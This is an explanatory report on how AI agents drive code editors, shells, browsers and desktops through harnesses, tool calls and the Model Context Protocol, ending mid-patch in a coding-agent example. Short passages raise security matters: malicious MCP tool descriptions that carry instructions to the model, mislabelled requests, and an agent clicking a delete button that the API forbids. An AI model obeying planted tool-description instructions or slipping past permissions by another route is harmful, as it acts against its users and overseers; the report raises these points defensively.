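# How AI agents use existing software: code editors, command lines, web browsers and desktop applications

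## Agents, tools and the ways into existing software

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until the task ends. Many agents operate programs that already exist, such as code editors, command lines, web browsers and office applications. A person might ask an agent to fix a fault in a company's code, fill in an expense form or move a meeting in a calendar, and the agent then uses the same software the person would have used. Nobody has to rebuild the software first, but how the agent connects to it affects how quickly and reliably the agent works.

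### Model and harness

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token from its predictions, adding that token to its input and repeating (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*). The result may be an essay, a program or a command that a computer could run. Many current models also take in images, but they return only text to the software around them, and this text does not by itself change anything outside the conversation.

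In the course lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, Lambert describes two requests that a model without tools cannot reliably handle. If asked who the president is today, the model may give an outdated name, which a single web search would correct. It also has no way to move research papers out of a downloads folder and rename them by date. Similarly, a model without tools can write that Tuesday's meeting is now on Thursday, but it cannot update the calendar.

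To turn such text into action, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program called the harness, which gives the model a list of tools. Each tool is an operation with a name, a stated purpose and a set of arguments. For example, "change event" takes an event and a new time. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that contains the tool's name and values for its arguments, and the harness carries out the operation. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

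The model and the harness usually run on different machines. Gunsilius and colleagues explain that a provider typically hosts the model in a data centre, while the harness runs in a separate environment, which may be the user's own computer, under the permissions the user has granted. When an agent deletes a file, the model writes the request and the harness deletes the file. This separation is useful because the harness is conventional software, so its developers can make it refuse a request or stop to ask the user.

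*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review by Zhu and Cai (2026), distinguishes the model, the harness, the environment and the person who grants authority, because people often call a system "more agentic" without saying which of these has changed. Authority to act is separate from capability, so a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one can have no power to act. The same model behaves very differently in different harnesses, so Lambert treats any benchmark score as a score for the model and harness together.

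### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move Tuesday's budget review to Thursday. The harness assembles the context, which contains the request, some standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The model reads this and writes a tool call requesting Tuesday's events. The harness runs the call and adds the events to the context. The model then writes a second call, which changes the date of the meeting. The harness runs that call too and adds the calendar's reply. When the model answers in prose without another call, the harness shows the answer to the user and the loop stops. Lambert writes a working version of this loop in about a dozen lines of Python.

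On every round, the harness sends the model the record so far, including the original request, each call and each result. Over a long task, this record can fill the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take into account at one time. Harnesses therefore cut or summarise older material as they go.

A conventional script could also fetch a list of events and change one of them, but a programmer would have to decide the steps in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses the next step itself. If Tuesday turns out to have two budget reviews, the model can look up who is attending each, or ask the user which one to move, even if nobody anticipated the duplicate. Gunsilius and colleagues note that people now largely reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model decides which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls in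 advance, the system is usually called a "workflow".

If the calendar rejects a change, the harness passes the error message to the model, just as it would pass on a successful result, and the model can try something else. The loop can also stop for reasons unrelated to success, such as a limit on output length or a refusal by the model, both of which Anthropic lists. Even when the software accepts a call, the result may not be what the user asked for. A calendar may, for example, acknowledge a change to the wrong budget review. *Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between an action the agent has attempted, a call the software has acknowledged, an effect that has taken place and an effect that someone has checked against the request.

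### Programs built for people

Most of the software that agents operate has a graphical user interface (GUI), with windows, menus and buttons for a person to see and click. One example is an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor that also lets programmers search a whole project, see mistakes underlined as they type and pause a running program to inspect it.

A command-line interface is older and plainer than a graphical one. The user types a command, the shell runs the program that the command names, and the program prints its output as text. One line can rename a thousand files, if the user knows what to type. People often find this harder than clicking, but it suits a language model because both the command and the output are text.

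A web browser fetches pages and draws them on the screen. Before drawing a page, it builds the document object model (DOM), a tree of the page's elements, such as headings, links and text boxes. A person viewing the page doesn't see this tree, but other programs can read it.

Many services also have an application programming interface, or API, which lets other programs call them directly, without using a graphical interface. For example, a phone's calendar app uses an API to fetch events from the calendar service, including those the user created on a laptop.

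### Four routes to the same calendar

These interfaces give an agent four ways to move the budget review.

On the first route, the agent makes a structured call to the calendar's API, specifying the operation, the event and the new time, and the service returns the updated event as data. The harness may reach the API through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which applications offer tools to agents. Zhu and Cai regard this route as the most legible because the service can check who is calling, reject malformed arguments and record the request. However, the service cannot check whether the agent has picked the right meeting. This route is available only where somebody has built the API and given the agent access to it.

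The second route is a typed command. If the calendar comes with a command-line program, the agent lists Tuesday's events with one command and moves the meeting with another. If not, the agent can write a short script that contacts the API and run the script from the shell. Coding agents usually work from the command line because it lets them write a program for a step that no existing tool covers.

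The third route is through the structure of the web page. The agent reads the DOM or the accessibility tree, a simplified description of an interface's controls that exists mainly for screen readers. It finds an item labelled with the meeting's name and time, tells the harness to open it, and enters Thursday's date in the field labelled as the date. Desktop windows have accessibility trees too. *LUMOS* (2026), which proposes a software layer built on these trees, notes that an agent needs to know a button's purpose, state, location and permitted actions. A screenshot may contain all of that, but the model has to work it out from pixels. The tree is less useful when an application leaves its controls unlabelled, because the agent then has little to read.

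The fourth route is the screen, and using software this way is called computer use. The harness takes a screenshot, the model finds the meeting in it and gives coordinates, and the harness uses the pointer to drag the meeting from Tuesday's column to Thursday's. A second screenshot shows whether it landed there. This works on almost anything a person can see and click. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes one such agent, points out that the graphical interface is the only workable way into software that has neither an API nor an MCP connection. But this route is less precise. Zhu and Cai note that the effect of a click depends on the window layout, the timing, the active field and application state that the screen may not show.

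All four routes, including the last, begin with a tool call. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 operations for controlling a desktop, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. The model requests a click with the same kind of structured text it would use to query a database. The routes differ in what the harness then does with the request. An agent can also combine routes. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, reads both the accessible content of an application and its visual appearance, according to GitHub (2026).

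Vendors broadly agree on the order in which an agent should try these routes. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* says that its coding agent, Claude Code, tries an MCP server first if one exists, then a shell command, then the browser, and finally the screen, the "broadest and slowest" option. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, which covers its app for office tasks, gives the example of the workplace chat service Slack, where fetching messages through a direct connection takes seconds, while navigating the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often. OpenAI's *Computer Use* likewise recommends a dedicated plugin or MCP server over the screen for accessing data and for repeatable operations. These companies are giving advice about their own products and provide no measurements, but their reasoning is easy to follow. Zhu and Cai reach the same order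 and add that the same rules should apply on every route. Otherwise, an agent that may not delete an event through the API could click the delete button instead.

### From recorded scripts to general agents

Programs that operate other programs are much older than language models. The survey *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024) describes how software testers wrote scripts that imitated a user, with tools such as Selenium for web pages and AutoIt and SikuliX for desktop applications. Businesses automated routine office work in the same way and called it robotic process automation (RPA). An RPA tool records mouse movements and keystrokes and replays them on demand, or it follows written rules.

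Such scripts work until the interface changes. For example, a browser script that finds a button by an exact identifier in the page's code, such as "submit-btn", fails when a developer changes that identifier. *UFO2* (2025), a paper on a language-model desktop agent, describes RPA scripts breaking silently after changes as small as reordered buttons or a relabelled menu, so people have to keep repairing them. Researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the resulting programs often worked only on the page structures or layouts used in training, and they could not follow complex instructions in ordinary language.

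Language models supplied that missing understanding once researchers had connected them to tools. In October 2022 the ReAct paper combined reasoning and action in a single stream of text, in which the model writes a thought, then an action, then reads the result. Lambert finds this pattern in every modern agent. In 2023 Toolformer showed that a model could learn to use tools in training. Its developers had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model further on the text with those calls included. The simple tools included a calculator, two search engines and a calendar. Companies now train models on the operations used in real work. Anthropic reports training Claude on thousands of successful runs that used its own standard tools for the shell, file editing and screen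 control.

Coding agents were the first to spread widely. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, they appeared around 2023 and came into widespread use in early 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code. Agents for general computer use developed alongside them. Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in late 2024 and warned that the model could misread screens and take wrong actions. OpenAI followed in early 2025 with a research preview of its Computer-Using Agent. In its safety report, OpenAI judged the system too unreliable to automate an operating system without human oversight. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model to developers in October 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google is bringing Gemini to Mac*.

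The older scripts are still useful. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a comparison of robotic process automation (RPA) and agents in healthcare, cites research in which agents handled changing interfaces better, but also a warning that agents may need more computing power and cost more to run at scale. A clinic that copies the same three fields between two unchanging programs every night has little need for a model to work out each click anew.

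### Where things stand in late 2026

During 2026, screen control moved from developers' experiments into everyday applications. In March, Anthropic let subscribers turn it on in Cowork and Claude Code (Anthropic, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). In April, OpenAI added it to its coding agent, Codex, which it said more than 3 million developers were using every week (OpenAI, *Codex for (almost) everything*, 2026). GitHub added it to Copilot on October 1, partly to reach old software that has no API, command line or MCP connection. Google added it to the Gemini app for Mac on November 19 (Levytam, *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop Apps and Websites for You*, 2026).

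The routes have matured at different paces. Work through the shell and code files is already routine and a large business. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. They also cite a survey of social scientists from February and March 2026, which shows that use has spread beyond programmers: 39% of economists regularly used coding agents. Xu and colleagues report that, with suitable arrangements, agents such as Codex and Claude Code now carry work across several days and sessions.

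Screen control is more provisional. Anthropic offers it as a finished feature to developers using its API, but in Cowork it is a beta that business plans do not include. GitHub's version is a public preview. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to the end of August 2026, find better evidence for agents being able to reach more software than for agents reliably finishing the job, recovering from mistakes or staying within their authority.

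The newest versions also let the owner keep using the computer while the agent works. Gemini for Mac works in a background window, and so does Claude on recent versions of macOS, where Anthropic says Claude doesn't take over the pointer or keyboard and asks before a task uses the full screen.

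## How a model's output becomes a call to a program

The model writes text and the harness turns that text into an operation, whichever route the agent takes to the calendar. The steps are easiest to see in the structured call to the calendar's API.

### One call from start to finish

Before the model starts on the user's request, the harness puts a description of each tool into the context window. For a tool that moves events, the description might look like this:

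```json
{
  "name": "change_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new start time. Use list_events first to find the event's ID.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": { "type": "string" },
      "new_start": { "type": "string", "description": "For example 2026-12-10T14:00" }
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a common text format for structured data. The part labelled `inputSchema` is a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. Here it requires two pieces of text, the event's identifier and the new start time. The model uses only this description to decide whether the tool fits the task, so if the description is vague, the model may choose wrongly even when the tool's code works.

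Suppose the agent has already listed Tuesday's events and found that the budget review has the identifier `evt_204`. The model then writes:

```json
{
  "name": "change_event",
  "arguments": { "event_id": "evt_204", "new_start": "2026-12-10T14:00" }
}
```

The harness parses this text, which means that it converts the characters into a name and a set of values that a program can use. It looks the name up in its list of tools and validates the arguments against the schema: both are present, and both are text. Then it runs the function that a developer has attached to `change_event`, and that function contacts the calendar service. When the service replies, the harness adds the reply to the context:

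```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Budget review now starts Thursday 10 December at 14:00." }
  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

An error comes back in the same form. If the model had picked Thursday, December 3, and that day had already passed, the calendar could reject the change and the harness would return a sentence such as "The new time must be in the future. Today is 5 December 2026", with `isError` set to true. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official MCP specification, separates such failures from faults in the request, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. It recommends that the harness show the model failures like the calendar error. Showing it request faults is optional, because the model is less likely to be able to fix them. The wording of the error also matters, because a bare "Error 400" would not tell the model what to correct.

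### How models learn to make calls

A model trained only to continue ordinary text would rarely produce a tool call at the right moment. Developers therefore train it further on conversations that begin with tool descriptions and contain correct calls where they are needed. This training makes the model likely to continue such conversations with the correct calls. Good training data also includes requests that need no tool and requests where the model should ask the user a question first.

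Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts whole tasks with working tools, a program or another model scores the outcome, and training makes the choices from successful attempts more likely. At this stage the model learns when to call a tool as well as how.

The model can apply what it learns in training to new tools. Its training probably didn't include `change_event`, but it did include many tool descriptions followed by calls that match them. The model also learns to put a marker before each call. The provider's software uses this marker to separate the call from the surrounding prose, then passes the call to the harness.

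### Valid form and correct content

Training makes a well-formed call likely, but a model can still leave out a closing brace or invent an argument that the tool does not have. Constrained decoding prevents both errors. The software that draws the model's tokens first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next. At every step, it sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and draws the next token from those.

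A tool for filing support tickets might have a priority field that accepts only "low", "medium", "high" or "critical". If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 50%, "high" 30% and "critical" 20% for this field, the software removes "urgent" because it is not on the list. This raises "high" to 60% and "critical" to 40%, and the ticket gets one of those two. Anthropic offers this as "strict mode". According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the grammar covers every tool in the request. The guarantee applies only to finished calls, since a limit on output length can cut a call off halfway.

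However, the grammar has no information about the user's calendar, so the call is valid even if `evt_204` is the wrong budget review. A required argument can also push the model to make up a value. Once it has started a call to `change_event`, it must supply an identifier to complete the call, even if it has never seen the right one. To avoid this, the model has to look up the event or ask the user before it begins the call.

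Schemas also leave out much of what a person would learn from using a system. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* discusses a ticket tool whose schema defines the due date only as text, so "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both valid, though the ticket system may accept only one of them. The schema also cannot express that a critical ticket should normally include the reporter's contact details. To address these gaps, Anthropic adds a few sample calls to the tool's description, which raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90% in its internal tests. Anthropic does not describe the test tasks.

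Constrained decoding does not prevent the most common failures, which according to the same article are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

### What a long list of tools costs

Every description takes up part of the context window, whether or not the task needs the tool. Anthropic counted the tokens for five workplace services:

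| Service | Tools | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub (code hosting) | 35 | 26,000 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21,000 |
| Sentry (error tracking) | 5 | 3,000 |
| Grafana (monitoring) | 5 | 3,000 |
| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 |

An agent connected to all five uses 55,000 tokens on tool descriptions before the user types anything. Jira, a program for tracking work, would add about 17,000 more, and Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work. The number of tools is a poor guide to how many tokens their descriptions use, because Slack's average about 1,900 tokens per tool and GitHub's about 740.

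The harness sends the whole record on every round, so the user could pay for the same descriptions dozens of times in one task. Prompt caching reduces the price by having the provider keep its processing of an opening stretch of text and reuse it as long as that stretch stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*, storing the text costs 25% more than ordinary input, but the savings cover the extra cost by the second request that reuses it. Caching doesn't free any space, because the descriptions are still in the context window.

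Long lists also make the model's choice harder. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has 30 to 50 to choose from. GitHub describes the same problem for the command-line version of Copilot, where a few dozen tool descriptions take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. A shell avoids much of this problem, because a single tool description gives the agent access to every command-line program on the machine.

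### Loading tools on demand

One remedy is to leave most descriptions out of the context until the model needs them. In Anthropic's version, the developer marks tools as deferred, and the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses constantly. When the user asks to move a meeting, for example, the model searches for "calendar". Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools and return up to five matches by default. They then add the full descriptions of those tools to the context, and the model calls one in the usual way.

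In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's tests with large tool libraries also rose, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are now old, and the newer one started higher and gained less, so the accuracy benefit may be smaller still for current models. The reduction in context does not depend on how good the model is.

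The developers of Spring, an open-source framework for Java programs, measured their own version of the technique on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Spring's *Smart Tool Selection* (2025) reports preliminary token savings of 34% to 64%. The saving depends on how much of the original token total came from tool descriptions, so an agent that reads long documents and has a few small tools will save very little.

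Searching for tools requires an extra exchange with the model, so GitHub skips it when an agent has fewer than about 30 tools. Anthropic suggests considering it from 10. In Copilot, a tool stays loaded for the rest of the conversation once the model has found it. OpenAI, which supports tool search from GPT-5.4 onwards, adds newly found tools at the end of the context window. This leaves the text before them unchanged, so the cache still works.

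The model can also miss a tool it would have used if the description had been in its context. Anthropic contrasts a tool called `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists dates, status, shipping and payment. A search for a customer's late delivery is much more likely to find the second. When nothing matches, the search returns an empty list, and the model may wrongly conclude that no suitable tool exists.

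### Calls written as code

Results fill the context window too. Anthropic gives the example of a manager who asks which members of a 20-person team have overspent their travel budget. If the agent makes one call at a time, it fetches 20 sets of expenses with 50 to 100 lines each. All the lines enter the context, and the model has to add up the expenses by predicting text.

The alternative is for the model to write a short program that makes the calls. The program runs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, and only what it prints goes back to the model. To move every Tuesday budget review in the next quarter, the model might write:

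```python
moved = 0
for event in list_events(title="Budget review", start="2027-01-01", end="2027-03-31"):
    if event.weekday == "Tuesday":
        change_event(event.id, event.start + two_days)
        moved += 1
print(moved, "meetings moved")
```

The model writes this program once, and the sandbox carries out a dozen or so calls without running the model again. In the travel example, the program does the sums and the model receives only the names of the two or three people who went over budget. On complex research tasks, Anthropic found that average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information. The technique also saves time, because each separate call would otherwise require another run of the model. OpenAI offers a similar feature, in which its models combine calls in JavaScript.

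The drawback is that the model no longer receives each result before the next action. If the search also returns another team's budget reviews, the program above moves those too, and the model gets back only a higher count than expected. Anthropic therefore recommends the method for operations that are safe to repeat, and advises against it where the model should reason about every intermediate result. The harness can still check individual calls, because Anthropic's system sends each call from the program to the developer's software as a separate request, labelled as coming from code.

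### The Model Context Protocol

So far, a developer has connected the calendar to one harness. If each of ten harnesses needed its own connector to each of fifty services, developers would have to write 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, they would write one implementation for each harness and one for each service, or 60 in total.

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Code, and it contains the harness. It creates a separate client to manage its connection to each server. In the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to Sentry's MCP server and another when it connects to a server that gives access to files. A server is a program that offers tools and passes each call on to the underlying service.

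An MCP server can run on the user's own laptop. For a local connection, the host starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it through the program's standard input and output (stdio). A remote server runs on the service's computers and receives ordinary web requests, using a method called Streamable HTTP. A local server typically has one client, while a remote server has many. Messages mean the same thing over both connections, but a remote server usually has to establish whose account it is accessing, and MCP uses the login standard OAuth for this.

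The client sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools a server offers. The server replies with a list of descriptions like the one for `change_event`, and the host combines the lists from all its servers before showing them to the model. Two servers may both have a tool called `search`, so the host should add a prefix to tell them apart. The server also states how long the client may keep the list before asking again, for example five minutes. It should always return the tools in the same order, because a reordered list would change the opening of the context and make the provider's cache useless.

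To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool name and arguments that the model wrote. The server replies in the form shown earlier, with a piece of text and an error flag. It can also return images, audio or structured data, and a tool may have a second schema for its output so that the client can check the result.

The specification requires clients to distrust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server, partly because a malicious description can contain instructions to the model. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. WebMCP, a separate proposal, would let individual web pages offer tools too.

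### From sessions to self-contained requests

MCP versions are named by date, and the July 28, 2026 version changed how clients and servers communicate. Under the previous version, dated November 25, 2025, a client had to send a remote server an `initialize` request before it could call a tool. The request contained the client's protocol version, name and supported features. The server replied with a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request, according to the Model Context Protocol project's post on the release candidate.

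This worked well in the setting for which Anthropic first designed MCP. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, describes that setting as a single application talking to a server on the same machine, where both could easily keep a record of the session. A popular remote service, however, runs many copies of its server and uses a program called a load balancer to distribute incoming requests among them. If one copy opened the session, the others had no record of it, so the operator had to route each client back to the same copy or give all the copies a shared record of sessions. If a connection dropped, the session could be lost.

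The new version has no sessions. Each request contains what the server needs to process it, so any copy can answer. A complete request to move the budget review looks like this:

```http
POST /calendar/mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: change_event
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
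  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_event",
    "arguments": { "event_id": "evt_204", "new_start": "2026-12-10T14:00" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "calendar-agent", "version": "2.1" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
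```

The model wrote only the tool's name and the two arguments, and the client added the rest. The lines at the top repeat the operation and the tool name so that a load balancer or security filter can handle the request without reading the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that reads the body to reject the request if these lines don't match it. Otherwise someone could label a deletion as a harmless search.

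The `_meta` block replaces the old opening exchange. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a server must reject a request that lacks either. The client's name is only recommended, and nobody verifies it, so a server should not rely on it for security. The sample request in the project's release announcement omits both required fields, so a developer who copied it would get an error. A client can use `server/discover` to learn a server's features in advance, or it can send a call and handle any version error.

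The change makes work mainly for developers with existing servers, who have to remove whatever depended on the session. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also marks several older features for removal, including sampling, which lets a server use the client's language model. These features will keep working for at least twelve months, and clients can fall back to the older protocol when they connect to an older server.

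### Handles that carry state between calls

Many tasks still require a server to keep data between calls. A shop has to store the contents of a customer's basket, and a browser tool has to track which page is open. Since the server can no longer tie this data to a session, it gives the model a handle, an identifier to include in later calls.

In the specification's example, the model calls `create_basket`, and the server replies that it has created the basket `bsk_a1b2c3`. To put something in the basket, the model passes the identifier back:

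```json
{
  "name": "add_item",
  "arguments": { "sku": "notebook-a5", "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3" }
}
```

The server stores the contents under that identifier and looks them up on each call. MCP treats the identifier as ordinary text, which appears first in a result and then in an argument.

The protocol's developers say they have found this better than hidden sessions, though they give no measurements. They reason that the model can see the handle and use it flexibly, for instance by keeping two baskets and comparing their totals, or by passing one to another stage of the task. Jones (2026), in *MCP Is Growing Up*, adds that the handle appears in logs, where people can follow what the agent did. But the model now has to copy the identifier correctly, and a harness that trims old results to save space could delete the only record of it.

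Handles also create a security problem if anyone who has one can use it. Jones, a vice president of the foundation that oversees MCP, warns against a `basket_id` that becomes "a magic token with unlimited power". The specification therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. If a server has no logins, the handle should be too long and random to guess, and it should expire. The tool's description should mention the expiry, and a call with an expired handle should return an error that explains the problem, so that the model can create a new basket.

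### Questions in the middle of a call

Sometimes a server needs an answer from the user before it can finish. Suppose the user has a dentist's appointment on Thursday at 14:00. The calendar server can reply to the `change_event` call with a question instead of a result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm_clash": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
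        "mode": "form",
        "message": "This clashes with Dentist at 14:00. Move the review anyway?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirm"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "c3RlcDE6ZXZ0XzIwNA"
}
```

The first request ends here. The client shows the user the question, collects a yes or no, and sends the original call again with a new request number, the answer and an exact copy of `requestState`, which contains the server's record of its progress. Because this record is sent with the request, a different copy of the server can complete the call. A server may send such a question only if the client has declared that it can handle one. The request above declares this with the word "elicitation", the protocol's term for asking the user.

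Before this version, the server sent its own request to the client while the original call stayed open (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). That required a lasting connection between the client and one copy of the server, which many services did not have. The database company Supabase ran its MCP server without sessions, so it could not easily add such questions. Supabase's head of product says in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that the new method makes it practical to confirm the price of a new project before creating it and to confirm a query that would delete data.

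`requestState` is a weak point in this arrangement because it passes through software that the server does not control. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat it as if an attacker had written it. If its contents affect what the user may access, the server must protect them with a cryptographic check that detects any alteration. The server should also make them expire quickly and tie them to one user and one request, so that nobody can reuse a confirmation for moving a meeting to approve something else.

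For jobs that take minutes or hours, an optional extension called Tasks lets the server return a handle for the job. The client then checks from time to time whether the job has finished.

### Governance and adoption

Anthropic released MCP in 2024 and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, names David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky as the lead maintainers. Changes now go through public written proposals, and a proposal for the core standard cannot become final until the project's test suite covers it. Jones argues that shared tests keep the standard from drifting towards whatever the largest company's software does.

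The release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the four main software kits for building MCP clients and servers. The kits for the programming languages Python and TypeScript have each passed a billion downloads in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a lower figure of more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Both figures overstate the number of people using the kits, because automated systems download the same kit each time they rebuild a program. Query counts are closer to actual use, and agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries received each month by Honeycomb, a company whose software monitors other programs.

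## How coding agents use editors, shells and language servers

A coding agent can work with only two tools. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes the usual pair as one tool that runs shell commands and another that views files and replaces text in them. With these, an agent can repair a program much as a programmer does.

### Repairing a failing test

Suppose a calendar program has a test that creates a one-hour budget review on Tuesday, moves it to Thursday and checks that it still lasts an hour. The test fails, and a programmer asks an agent to repair the program. The agent starts by running the test:

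```
$ pytest -q tests/test_events.py::test_move_keeps_duration
E  assert datetime.timedelta(days=-2, seconds=3600) == datetime.timedelta(seconds=3600)
```

The test expected a duration of 3,600 seconds, but the result is minus two days plus an hour, so the meeting now ends before it starts. The agent searches the source code for the function that moves events, then reads a few lines of the file:

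```
$ grep -rn "def move_to" src/
src/events.py:41:    def move_to(self, new_start):
src/rooms.py:18:    def move_to(self, new_room):

$ sed -n '41,45p' src/events.py
    def move_to(self, new_start):
        self.start = new_start

    def rename(self, new_title):
        self.title = new_title
```

`grep` prints every line that contains a given piece of text, and this `sed` command prints lines 41 to 45. The match in `rooms.py` moves a meeting to another room, so it is irrelevant. In `events.py`, `move_to` changes the start of the event but leaves the end on Tuesday. The model therefore writes a tool call that adds a line to set the end (`\n` stands for a line break):

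```json
{
  "name": "replace_text",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "src/events.py",
    "old_text": "        self.start = new_start",
    "new_text": "        self.start = new_start\n        self.end = new_start + self.duration"
  }
}
```

The agent runs the test again and gets exactly the same error, so it looks up how the program calculates the duration:

```
$ grep -n -A 1 "def duration" src/events.py
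34:    def duration(self):
35-        return self.end - self.start
```

The program subtracts the start from the end each time it needs the duration. The new line does this after the start has moved to Thursday, so the end stays on Tuesday. The agent swaps the two lines in a second edit, and the test passes. It should then run the other tests in case the change has broken something else.

Real repairs take many more steps. In *SWE-Master* (2026), two open-weight models averaged 82 and 97 turns per task on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if the project's tests pass afterwards.

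### SWE-agent and interfaces for agents

Early coding agents typically used an unmodified shell. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of user and need their own interface, which it called an agent-computer interface. People can skim past irrelevant output, but every line takes up part of a model's context window and may distract the model. Many shell commands that edit a file also print nothing, so the model isn't shown what changed.

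The SWE-agent system added a small set of commands to the shell. The search commands listed at most 50 matches and prompted the agent for a narrower query if there were more. A viewer showed 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result. A linter, which checks code without running it, rejected edits that introduced major errors such as broken syntax.

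Yang and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time and tested each version with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| All earlier results kept in full, not just the last five | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
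| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Each task is worth a third of a percentage point, so the last two rows differ by only two tasks. The agent did worse with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as many editors do for people, than with no search commands. It tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget or context window. The linter helped because mistakes led to more mistakes. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure.

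Newer models depend less on such help to solve a task. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, gave three models six interfaces with similar capabilities and ran them 11,700 times on 65 issues. Each model solved a similar share of the issues with every interface, including a plain shell.

The interface still affected reliability and the number of steps and tokens used. The weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had a 2.0% chance of solving an issue in all nine of nine attempts. Adding simple tools for searching, viewing and editing raised that to 9.4%. The two stronger models gained at most about three percentage points on the same kind of measure. Letting the models write Python instead of making separate tool calls cut steps by 41.6% and tokens by 56.3%, with similar success. A tool for writing down intermediate thoughts had little effect.

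### Edit formats

Editing has changed too. SWE-agent's model chose lines by number, while the tool in the calendar example finds them by their text. An edit format determines how the model identifies the place to change, and therefore how an edit can go wrong:

| Format | What the model writes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The complete new file | High cost, and accidental changes elsewhere |
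| Search and replace | The old text and the new text | No match, or several matches |
| Patch | Changed lines with some unchanged lines around them | The surrounding lines do not match |
| Line range | Line numbers and the new text | The lines have moved, so the edit overwrites others |
| Function name | A name and the new function | Another function has the same name |

A patch, also called a diff, marks added lines with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign. As a patch, the complete calendar repair adds one line:

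```diff
--- a/src/events.py
+++ b/src/events.py
@@ -41,2 +41,3 @@
     def move_to(self, new_start):
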